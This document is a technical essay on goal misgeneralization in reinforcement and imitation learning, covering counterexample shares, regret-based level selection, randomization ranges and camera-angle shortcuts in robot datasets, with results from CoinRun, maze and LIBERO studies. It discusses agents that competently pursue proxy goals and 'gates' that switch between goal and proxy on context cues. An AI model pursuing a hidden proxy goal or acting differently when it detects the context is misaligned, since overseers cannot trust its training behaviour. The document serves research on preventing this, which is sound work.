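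The theorem shows only that training *could* end with the proxy, because it makes no assumptions about which policies are easier for a network to learn. Exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee success either, since a larger share of counterexamples makes the plain proxy perform too poorly but doesn't penalize a gate that handles every training counterexample.

In practice nobody knows ε in advance, so useful estimates of how many counterexamples to add come from experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in a different fraction of the levels for each. They then tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often an agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. Randomizing just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures, and larger shares reduced them further. They also worked out how often an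 agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident, so that they wouldn't mistake accidental contact for having learned to pursue the coin.

The earlier study didn't test any counterexample shares between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, using three 13 × 13 grid mazes based on environments from that study. Their baseline method draws new levels from a fixed mixture throughout training, with counterexamples making up between 0.001% and 10%.

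| World | Rewarded goal | Proxy | Ordinary level | Counterexample | Share needed to avoid the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

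Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in counterexamples, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn the task.

The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In two of the three worlds, 1% wasn't enough, even though it amounted to a very large number of counterexamples. Each training run in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, with 256 mazes running in parallel for 128 steps between updates. If each update used 256 new mazes, the run drew about 1.6 million of them. With α at 1%, about 16,000 of those would have been counterexamples, and the agent still learned to go to the corner.

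The reward an agent loses on each counterexample may explain part of the difference between the worlds. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects too many keys still opens chests, only later. Future rewards shrink by 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour reduces the reward for a chest by only about 5%, unless the agent runs out of time. But this can't be the whole explanation, since an agent that waits in the wrong corner gets no cheese at all, and that world also needed about 10%.

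The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent observes. The agent in Cheese on a Dish receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical ones marked the dish. With only one grid for the dish, the agent was fairly robust even with small shares of counterexamples. The extra copies added no information but made the agent much more likely to pursue the dish.

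Longer training helps a little, as the theorem suggests, because it brings the agent closer to the best possible return and so reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough. A designer who can add more counterexamples should probably do that before training several times as long.

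Too many counterexamples can also reduce performance on ordinary cases. At shares up to 10%, the agents in all three worlds still performed well in ordinary levels. But in Keys and Chests, agents trained only on counterexamples did worse in ordinary levels, which they had never seen. For image questions, Yang and colleagues found that training on a larger proportion of counterexamples improved accuracy on new counterexamples but reduced it on ordinary questions. If counterexamples are easy to make, a share of about 10% seems a more sensible starting point than 2%. The designer can then test the agent on both kinds of level and adjust the share.

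### Raising the share during training

The designer doesn't have to fix the share of counterexamples in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose levels by *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the current agent's return. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in counterexamples and low regret in ordinary levels. Selecting levels with high regret therefore gives the agent more counterexamples until it learns to handle them.

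The simpler of their two methods samples levels from the usual mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-regret levels in a buffer of 4,096 for training. The more advanced method also makes small random changes to levels from the buffer, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the new versions if they have high regret too. A single rare counterexample can therefore quickly turn into many similar ones.

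Their Theorem 2 describes the ideal version, in which an adversary can choose any distribution of levels and always picks the one where the policy's regret is highest. If that regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the policy's return is within ε of optimal on every other distribution of the same levels. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero because the theorem assumes the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them. If a policy lost more than ε in any level, the adversary could choose that level, and the policy's worst-case regret would exceed ε.

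In principle this also rules out most gates. If an agent abandons the proxy only in front of a blue background, it has high regret on a counterexample with a green background, and the adversary will select that level if the generator can produce it. If the generator makes only counterexamples with blue backgrounds, the guarantee doesn't cover green ones, and randomly changing the walls won't add them.

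Regret-based selection generally worked well. In Cheese in the Corner, every version avoided the proxy with a 1% share of counterexamples, while the fixed mixture failed at that share. The most advanced version avoided the proxy in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, including one level in 100,000. But it relied on a program that computes the exact best possible return in each maze, which is rarely possible in more realistic environments.

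Without such a program, the method has to estimate the best possible return. A practical option is to use the highest return achieved on the level so far. In Keys and Chests, the more advanced method did worse than the fixed mixture when it used this estimate. The counterexamples there have only three chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, and the estimate stays too low. The method then underestimates the agent's regret in the levels it most needs.

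Selecting levels by low return instead of high regret doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers tried it in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer had no path to the cheese for most training mixtures. No agent can score above zero in these levels, so the agent can't learn anything from them. It is therefore hard to avoid estimating the best possible return.

Regret-based selection also took about twice as much computing time as the fixed mixture, because estimating regret requires playing levels. If the designer already knows the proxy and can easily build counterexamples, increasing their share directly is simpler. Regret-based selection is more useful when the generator can already produce counterexamples but nobody knows where to find them.

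### Checking what the counterexamples have in common

Even 2% may be more counterexamples than a designer could build by hand. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 generated levels, so 2% would be about 2,000 levels, each with its own layout and coin position. In the mazes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the programs for both kinds of level placed walls independently, with a probability of 25% at each free position, and gave the mouse a random starting point. The two studies show that a small share of counterexamples can be enough when the levels are generated, but not that a few hand-made environments would be.

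Both studies also tested the agents on the same kinds of counterexamples used in training. If all the training counterexamples had shared some feature, the test levels would have shared it too, and a gate that relied on it would have passed. This probably didn't matter much for their results, because random generation left few features for a gate to use, but a test like this could be badly misleading with twenty hand-made levels.

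A direct test of the difference would train two groups of CoinRun agents with the same share of counterexamples, one with 2,000 different counterexamples and the other with 20 hand-made ones, each repeated 100 times. Neither study made this comparison, so the best evidence about narrow sets of counterexamples comes from supervised learning.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) give an early example with language models in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They used BERT, a small model by current standards, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model tended to assume that a sentence follows if it shares most of its words with the first. "The bank lent Maria money" implies "the bank lent money to Maria", but not "the bank lent Maria". On pairs like these, the model was right about 99.9% of the implications but only 2% of the contradictions.

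To make counterexamples, Rozen and colleagues turned real sentences into templates by replacing several phrases with blanks, then asked people to suggest words to fill them. Combining the suggestions gave hundreds of sentences per template. They made 91,000 sentence pairs from 28 templates for verbs like "lend" and 602,000 from 30 templates about numbers. After training on up to 4,000 of the verb pairs, the model got about 90% of the contradictions right, even with templates it hadn't seen.

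The 4,000 pairs behind that apparently complete success came from both simple and complicated sentences. When the researchers trained the model only on short, simple sentences, it did worse on long, complicated ones than a model trained on complicated sentences, which did well on both kinds. The choice of verb mattered much less, as the model handled new verbs almost as well as familiar ones.

Pairs such as "more than 7 years" and "more than 2 years" test whether the model can compare quantities. When trained on numbers from a wide range, it was almost perfect after 100,000 examples. But when it trained only on numbers from 30 to 49, its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorized particular pairs of numbers. More examples from the same range reinforced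 this narrower proxy.

Current models are much better with numbers, so we can learn little about them from these percentages. But the results still show that a designer can't tell in advance which kinds of variety matter. The training data needed new sentence structures and number ranges but not new verbs, and this became clear only in tests outside the training range.

Later work separates the effects of number and variety more clearly. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, under certain assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

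k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones, |E| is the number of environments, and γ measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. Multiplying by |E| gives the total number of examples, and |E| cancels out. For a given γ, spreading the same examples over more environments therefore doesn't help, unless the new environments vary in a spurious direction that the old ones didn't.

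Yang and colleagues come closer to changing the number of counterexamples while keeping their variety fixed. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on about 70% of their 124 types of shortcut and tested it on types it hadn't seen. With one real image per type, its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6%. With ten synthetic images per type, it reached 78.4%. More examples of the same types seemed to help a lot, although the switch from real to synthetic images may have made the shortcuts more obvious.

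The improvement carried over to new types of shortcut, which is encouraging because it suggests that counterexamples to many known proxies might also protect against some unknown ones. But training reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14%. The authors think the model had been relying on shortcuts to answer those questions. Alternatively, the model may have learned to distrust the most obvious answer, since that answer was wrong in all the counterexamples. That distrust would also be a proxy, and it would carry over to new counterexamples just as well.

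A designer with time to make only a few dozen counterexamples can get more variety by editing ordinary levels than by building new ones. In CoinRun, the designer could pick 50 ordinary levels at random and move only the coin in each, so that everything else varies as it does in the rest of training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an automated version of this. They started with a mixture that contained no counterexamples and let the regret-based method move objects within existing mazes or change the numbers of keys and chests. In all three worlds, this prevented agents from learning the proxy. But the method could make new edits throughout training, so the result doesn't show that 50 edited levels would be enough.

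The designer should check how much the edits vary, as well as whether any cue distinguishes the edited levels from the others. If every edit puts the coin on a ledge near the start, the agent could learn to look there first and run right if the coin isn't there.

Designers can find such gaps by moving only the goal and keeping the rest of the level fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with 122 cheese positions in a single maze. Some of their agents reached the cheese in most positions but failed in others, and a designer can add the next counterexamples at the positions where they failed.

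## Choosing what to randomize and how widely

To randomize broadly, the designer lists the environment's features, decides which to vary, sets a range for each, and checks that an agent can still learn the task. The choice of features matters most, because environments can differ in thousands of ways without ever separating the goal from its proxy.

### More levels improve skill, not the goal

In the study that introduced CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues measured how many levels an agent has to train on before it plays new ones equally well. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level in every episode and saw about two million in total. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. These are some of the results for the better of the two networks in the main comparison:

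| Levels in the training set | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between its performance on old and new levels had almost disappeared. The number needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved only 87% of new ones, and it took about 128,000 mazes to close the gap. In the later benchmark of 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close it.

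These experiments measured whether an agent's skill carries over to new levels, but not whether its goal does. The coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so an agent that was only trying to move right could have solved all of them.

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels, about six times the largest fixed set in the table, and the agents still learned to run to the right. Shah and colleagues drew from a pool of almost 100 million levels and got the same result when the coin was always at the end of the level. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by running into them.

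Training on more levels can even turn a harmless failure into goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent trained in too narrow a set of environments memorizes sequences of actions and simply breaks down when something changes. Adding levels prevents this breakdown, but if the coin is at the right end of every level, the agent becomes very good at running right instead of at getting the coin.

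Randomizing the picture has the same limitation. Cobbe and colleagues covered parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles during training, a technique they compare to domain randomization. Agents trained this way on 500 levels did better on new levels, but nothing in the training discouraged running right.

The same study included a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random across the platforms. An agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to find them all, so running right is a poor substitute for seeking coins. The generator could therefore have varied coin placement in ordinary CoinRun too, but this wasn't necessary for measuring skill, which was the game's purpose.

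### Widening the range of the goal's position

Once the designer varies the right feature, the next decision is how far to vary it. Two experiments gave quite different answers.

Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of a CoinRun level the coin could be. They set a starting point, such as 80% of the way along, and randomly chose the coin's horizontal position between there and the end, in steps of 10%. The coin then dropped onto the first solid surface below. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The results are averages over ten training runs, so they are unlikely to be a fluke.

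A narrow range can still produce a large share of counterexamples. If the coin is equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, it is short of the end in two thirds of levels. An agent running right will hit some of those coins by accident, so fewer than two thirds of the levels are counterexamples. The share is still probably well above the 2% that made such a difference when Langosco and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the level.

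Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in mazes, where the agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. They trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the top right corner, varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares, and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

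Mini and colleagues examined these agents in more detail. The mazes lie on a 25 × 25 grid, so a region 5 squares wide covers 20% of each side, the same proportion as the successful coin range in CoinRun. The agent trained with that region reached the cheese in only 71% of the test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Agents trained with regions one or two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

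A region 15 squares wide covers 60% of each side of the grid and 36% of its area. The agent trained with this region was still less likely to reach the cheese when it was further from the corner, after allowing for the distance the agent had to travel. The estimate for each region size comes from only about 550 mazes, so its direction is more reliable than its magnitude. Some mazes were smaller than the full grid, so the region covered a larger part of those.

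Nobody has established why 20% was enough in CoinRun but not in the mazes. The following explanations are conjectures.

One possible reason is that the two agents see their environments differently. CoinRun's screen is centred on the player, so a coin on a nearby platform looks much the same halfway along the level as it does near the end. What the agent learns about coins in the last fifth of the level should therefore carry over to the rest. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so it can read its position relative to the corner from any frame. If the cheese appears only in one part of the picture, the agent gets no practice responding to it elsewhere.

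The amount of reward the proxy loses also matters. An agent that runs past a coin and never turns back gets nothing. In the maze, however, an agent can go to the corner first and then look for the cheese. Delays reduce reward as little here as in Keys and Chests, so a detour of 20 steps loses only about 2% of it. "Go to the corner, then get any cheese nearby" is a narrower proxy that earns almost full reward as long as the region is small.

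Mini and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. The agent they studied most closely was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. This would fit an agent that heads for the corner by default and goes after cheese only when the cheese is nearby. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an agent whose only aim is to reach the cheese quickly, because it can't walk through walls.

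The training methods also differed. Shah and colleagues' agents had a form of memory and nearly 100 million levels available, while Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory and 100,000 levels. But this can't easily explain the whole difference. Langosco and colleagues used the same kind of memoryless agent in CoinRun, where randomly placing a small share of the coins was enough for a large improvement. In Cheese in the Corner, the agents needed a larger share of counterexamples, even though the cheese in them could be anywhere, so mazes seem to be harder even when the range is as wide as possible.

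This could be tested directly by giving the CoinRun agent a view of the whole level, or centring the maze agent's view on the agent, and repeating both experiments. Until someone runs this test, the safest choice is to place the goal at random anywhere the agent can reach. This usually takes no more work than choosing a smaller region, and designers don't have to guess how far the agent will generalize.

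### Listing the features

The list should start with everything that determines where the reward is, since only these features can separate the goal from a proxy based on location. It should then cover everything else the agent can observe, because any of those features could become a context cue. Physics comes last for this purpose, because although randomizing it matters a great deal for robots, it does so mainly by preventing handling errors, such as dropping objects after training with the wrong friction.

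Robotics offers the best evidence on what happens when a designer leaves a group of features out of the randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations. They randomized the physics, added noise to the observations, and modeled effects the simulator normally omitted, such as slack in the motors and delayed actions. They then trained policies without one of these groups and, in ten trials per policy, counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time.

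| Randomization during training | Median targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| Everything | 13 |
| Everything except observation noise | 8.5 |
| Everything except physics | 2 |
| Everything except the added effects | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 |

The fully randomized policy reached 50 targets in its best trial and one in its worst, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance, though the difference between 13 and 2 is less likely to be.

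Observation noise mattered more when the hand relied on cameras instead of a precise motion-tracking system. With cameras, removing the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. A feature that seems unimportant in one version of a system can become important when another part changes, so the designer should keep it on the list of features to randomize.

The same researchers briefly tried a sphere, but the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they hadn't randomized any parameters related to rolling. A block barely rolls, so these parameters would have been easy to overlook.

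There doesn't seem to be a general ranking of which features matter most to randomize. *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) reports that randomizing geometry mattered more than randomizing dynamics for another robot hand. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, compared five features using more than 10,000 trials on real robots. The robots ran vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Randomizing camera position and table height helped more than randomizing background textures or lighting.

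Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the robot sees and how it moves. Spatial variation also makes a particular proxy fail. If the table is always the same height, a robot can learn to lower its gripper by a fixed amount instead of lowering it to the object. That habit would still work with new wallpaper but not with a higher table. This explanation about the proxy is an interpretation of their result, since they measured task success and didn't test for proxies.

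They also found that redrawing the features at every simulation step worked better than redrawing them once per episode. This could also help against gates, because a background that changes from frame to frame is a poor signal of what kind of episode the agent is in. Features such as the coin's position can't be redrawn at every step, since they have to stay fixed during an episode for the task to make sense.

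All of this evidence concerns skill. The OpenAI hand received a new target orientation each time it reached the previous one, so its goal varied throughout training, even in the version with no other randomization. A designer can use these studies to estimate the downsides of randomization and identify which features affect performance, but they don't show that randomizing friction or lighting makes an agent pursue the right goal.

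Even a careful list can include only features that the simulator lets the designer change. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show that randomizing a simulator's physical parameters amounts to disturbing the forces at a robot's joints, but only in ways that the simulator's equations permit. They instead generate the disturbances with a small neural network, drawing its weights at random for each episode. These disturbances depend on what the robot is doing, and the designer doesn't have to specify which physical effect they represent. In their experiments, a walking humanoid trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than one trained with ordinary randomization.

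This covers gaps in the physics, not in the goal. A random disturbance at the joints will never move the coin.

### Setting the ranges

The designer chooses both the limits of a range and the distribution of values within it. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the designer very rarely draws values near it.

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated robot arms trained from demonstrations to pick up a red cube and pass it from one to the other. Six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, lay on the table, always in the same places and the same colours. The robot completed 89% of transfers with these cubes in place but only 23% when the researchers removed them.

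The researchers then randomized the number, colours and positions of the extra cubes. They drew the number of extra cubes, i, from 1 to 6 with probability proportional to i^k, so a larger k makes larger numbers of cubes more common. The middle columns of this table follow from that formula.

| Training scenes | Average number of extra cubes | Scenes with only one extra cube | Transfers completed with no extra cubes |
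|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed cubes | 6 | None | 23% |
| Always six, randomized (k = ∞) | 6 | None | 34% |
| k = 6 | 5.6 | About 0.001% | 48% |
| k = 3 | 5.2 | 0.2% | 61% |
| k = 0 | 3.5 | 17% | 91% |

Randomizing colours and positions while keeping six cubes on the table helped only a little. The number of cubes also had to vary, because that number changed in the test. The last three rows all use a range of 1 to 6 cubes, yet success rises from 48% to 91% as the distribution within that range becomes more even.

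Chen and colleagues conclude that randomization helps when the training environments overlap enough with the test environment. None of theirs strictly overlapped with it, because every training scene had at least one extra cube, but the scenes were close enough for the robot to succeed. With k = 0, every number from 1 to 6 is equally likely, and a designer with no information about the test would probably choose the same distribution. An even spread is a sensible default for features that affect the goal, and a designer should have a good reason before concentrating on the most familiar cases.

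For physical parameters, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system first and then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty. Andrychowicz and colleagues did roughly this, centring many parameters on calibrated values and choosing a suitable range for each. They multiplied the object's dimensions by 0.95 to 1.05, its mass by 0.5 to 1.5, and the calibrated joint damping by 0.3 to 3.

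Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a more formal version. Their method finds the distribution of simulator parameters that makes recordings from the real system most probable. They prove that, under certain conditions, this distribution converges to the true parameters as the recordings accumulate. One condition is that some setting of the simulator matches reality exactly, which is never quite true in practice.

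Drawing uniformly from wide ranges has a much weaker guarantee. Fickinger and colleagues tighten an earlier result for an idealized case with M clearly distinguishable simulators and episodes of H steps. Their upper limit on the performance lost in the real system is proportional to M³ log(MH). Doubling the number of candidate simulators multiplies this limit by slightly more than eight, though the actual loss could be far smaller.

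Fitting the ranges to data would be a mistake for features that separate the goal from a proxy. As the data grow, the fitted distribution shrinks towards a single point. If every recording comes from a level with the coin on the right, the fitted distribution will put the coin on the right, and training will no longer include counterexamples to "go right". A designer can safely fit the friction to recordings, but should set the range of the coin's position to cover everywhere a coin could be.

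*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also advises preserving plausible dependencies between parameters, because unrealistic combinations can teach the agent to ignore things that matter. If large objects are nearly always heavier, for example, it may be better to draw size and weight together. This might seem to conflict with the idea that broad randomization should draw every feature independently to prevent gates.

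The conflict mostly disappears once the designer knows which features have to be independent. Size and weight can depend on each other, provided their joint distribution is the same in ordinary environments and in counterexamples. The designer can draw all the scenery and physics together from a realistic distribution, then draw the position of the goal separately.

### Checking that an agent can still learn the task

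Wider ranges make a task harder to learn. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 years of simulated experience to train their robot hand without randomization and about 100 years to reach the same performance with full randomization. Training time on their computers rose from an hour and a half to 50 hours. Most of the extra time went into learning to cope with different physical dynamics.

*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large randomization made training diverge, so its method starts with narrow ranges and widens them once the agent succeeds often enough. Training can also suffer when the network is too small. With an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues' smaller network solved 91% of its training levels, while their larger one solved 98%. In the later 16-game benchmark, the same small network almost completely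 failed to train.

Randomizing over modest ranges need not reduce training reward much. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a drone that learned to balance a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% in either direction. Its average reward was about 7% lower during training than that of a drone trained with fixed values, but 46% higher over 1,000 test episodes with randomized values. The tests probably used the same ranges as the training, so they don't show how either drone would cope with larger changes.

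Agents trained with very wide ranges also tend to become overcautious. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this and harder learning as drawbacks of covering more possible differences between simulation and reality. According to *Physical AI*, ranges that are too broad make policies cautious without fixing the failures that appear once the robot is in use.

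For example, suppose an agent can jump across a gap, which earns 10 points in normal gravity and 0 in strong gravity, or take a slower route that earns 9 points in either. If a fraction q of the training episodes have strong gravity, jumping earns 10(1 − q) points on average, so the slower route is better when q is above 10%. An agent that can't tell how strong gravity is will then take the slower route every time, even if it never meets strong gravity after training.

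Overcaution is easy to mistake for a wrong goal. An agent that leaves a coin on a high ledge might be following a proxy, or it might have learned that high jumps are too risky. The designer can check by putting a coin somewhere easy to reach but well away from the proxy's route. If the agent also ignores this coin, it probably has the wrong goal.

Ranges that are too wide can also create the cues that broad randomization should remove. Suppose the designer draws gravity and the coin's position independently, but no agent can reach a ledge when gravity is strong. Like the mazes with no path to the cheese, levels with strong gravity and a coin on a ledge do not discourage the agent from pursuing the proxy, so the only counterexamples that work have weak or normal gravity.

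An agent could now learn to run right when gravity is strong and seek the coin otherwise. This policy loses no reward in training. It fails after training if the agent meets strong gravity in a level where the coin is off its path but within reach. Drawing the parameters independently doesn't prevent this, because they become dependent only once the impossible levels drop out.

The designer should therefore count solvable levels separately for each part of a feature's range, not just overall. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels in each of their 16 games are solvable, but even at that rate, every counterexample in a small part of the range could be impossible. If so, the designer can narrow the range or add counterexamples that are solvable there, such as a coin on a lower ledge.

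To measure how much the randomization hurts performance, the designer can train a second agent in the same environment with fixed physics and scenery, then compare both agents under those fixed conditions. If the randomized agent does much worse, a larger network or longer training may be enough to fix this. If neither is enough, the designer should first narrow the ranges of the physical parameters, since randomizing them accounted for most of the extra training time in the OpenAI experiment. Colours and textures can keep their full ranges as long as the agent still learns, because they are the features a gate could detect most easily. The designer should narrow the range of the goal's position last, since doing so brings back the proxy.

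## Spreading counterexamples across contexts in robot data

A simulator can change the table, lighting and camera angle for every episode with almost no extra work. On a real robot, someone has to move the camera, change the tablecloth and demonstrate the task again, so a designer can include much less variation.

A designer with a small budget can get more from it by combining the two designs, aiming the counterexamples at a known proxy but drawing their context cues from the same distribution as the ordinary training data. If one ordinary episode in ten has a dark tablecloth, so does one counterexample in ten. Even if the scenery doesn't vary much, the policy then can't use it to tell counterexamples from ordinary episodes, and so can't learn to switch between the goal and the proxy based on scenery.

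The robots in this section learn by copying demonstrations rather than by earning rewards, so a counterexample here is a demonstration in which following the proxy would lead to the wrong action.

### Robots that followed the camera angle

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, and the recordings have little in common. Xing and colleagues examined 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open dataset of this kind. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one collection. They also show that three policies trained on this dataset all tried to pick up a Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task came from one collection, and the Coke task was found only in another.

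To study the cause, Xing and colleagues trained policies in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions. In all ten tasks, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl started in a different place in each task, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction named that place. Each task had 200 demonstrations, made by showing each of 50 recorded movements from four random camera angles.

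The researchers divided the tasks into two groups and gave each group its own range of camera angles, so the angle partly predicted where the bowl would be. In the tests they swapped the ranges. A policy that relied on the camera angle would then reach for the place where the bowl had been in training with that angle.

The researchers tested three models. Diffusion Policy takes only images as input, with no instruction. MiniVLA is a vision-language-action model with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained both from scratch. The third, π0, is a stronger vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, and they fine-tuned it on the new demonstrations.

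Besides the success rate, they measured how far each policy relied on the shortcut. People watched a video of every test and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera angle, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear or in between. A policy's shortcut score is the average of its test scores.

Widening each group's range of camera angles reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three models, and so did moving the two ranges closer together. Using more bowl positions per group helped the two models that take instructions, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without an instruction, Diffusion Policy had difficulty identifying which parts of the image mattered. As the data improved, the models usually stopped following the shortcut before they could do the task properly, so a model with a low success rate may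 no longer be following the shortcut.

It also helped to mix the two groups' bowl positions across the table instead of keeping them on separate sides, even though each position still came with only one range of camera angles, so the data contained no new counterexamples. Mixing probably helped by making the shortcut harder to learn. When the groups are on separate sides, the camera angle predicts which side to reach for, which is much of what the robot needs to know to find the bowl.

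These experiments show the direction of each effect more reliably than its size, because the researchers looked for camera angles at which the behaviour changed from robust to shortcut-reliant and used different settings for each model.

### Ten viewpoints were worse than two

Xing and colleagues then increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success rate on new pairings fell to zero, even though the test positions and viewpoints were the same for both versions.

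The extra viewpoints made the shortcut more accurate. If five tasks share each of two viewpoints, the viewpoint narrows the ten tasks to five, and the policy still needs the bowl's position or the instruction to choose among them. The viewpoint supplies 1 of the 3.3 bits needed to pick one task out of ten. When each task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint supplies all 3.3 bits, and a policy can reproduce every demonstration without using the bowl's position.

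A designer could use all ten viewpoints safely without recording more demonstrations. The ten tasks have 2,000 demonstrations in total, enough to film each task 20 times from each viewpoint. The viewpoint would then carry no information about the task. Counting how many tasks each viewpoint appears with is therefore a more useful check on a dataset than counting the viewpoints.

Whole scenes can also act as a shortcut. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy that received camera images but no instructions. On three sets of LIBERO tasks, where each scene had only one task, it succeeded 86% to 99.6% of the time. On a fourth set, where several tasks shared the same scene, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for a policy that also received instructions. When the scene determines the task, training puts little pressure on a policy to use the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language*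 (2026) finds the resulting failure in current models, which tend to carry out a scene's familiar task when instructed to do a different one.

Varying the viewpoint also doesn't remove shortcuts that rely on other features. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Eye*, trained a real robot arm to put pens in a holder. They filmed the demonstrations from many camera positions but always left the holder in the same place. The robot succeeded 95% of the time with the holder there and 71.9% of the time after they moved it by its own diameter. Another policy, trained with the holder in varied places and a camera that moved during some demonstrations, succeeded 91.9% and 90.6% of the time in the same two tests. Since both the holder and the camera varied more, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

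### A third object filmed from both sides

Xing and colleagues repeated the camera experiment on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time, so only the instruction and the camera distinguished the tasks. They then tested the robot with the cameras swapped.

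The first repair added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. The second used the image-generation model ZeroNVS to create a synthetic view from the opposite camera for every recorded image.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original two groups | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views from the opposite camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

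The experiment was small, with ten trials for each of the two swapped pairings, so the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement from 4 to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two repairs easily could be. The shortcut scores also depend on human judgement, particularly the half points, but they moved in the same direction as the success rates, which is reassuring.

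Adding the third object worked even though its demonstrations didn't rule out every shortcut. They are counterexamples to "fetch whatever usually goes with this camera", and they occur with both cameras. But the robot could still have fit all the training data by learning a narrower proxy, which is to fetch the third object when the instruction mentioned it and follow the camera otherwise. If the third object made up half of each camera's demonstrations, the camera would still have provided half a bit of information about the instruction, compared with one bit without the third object.

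The shortcut score of 0 suggests that the robot learned the more general rule of following the instruction. π0's earlier training already included instructions, which may have made this rule easier to learn. A policy trained from scratch might not generalize as well from one extra object, and Xing and colleagues didn't test that on the real arm.

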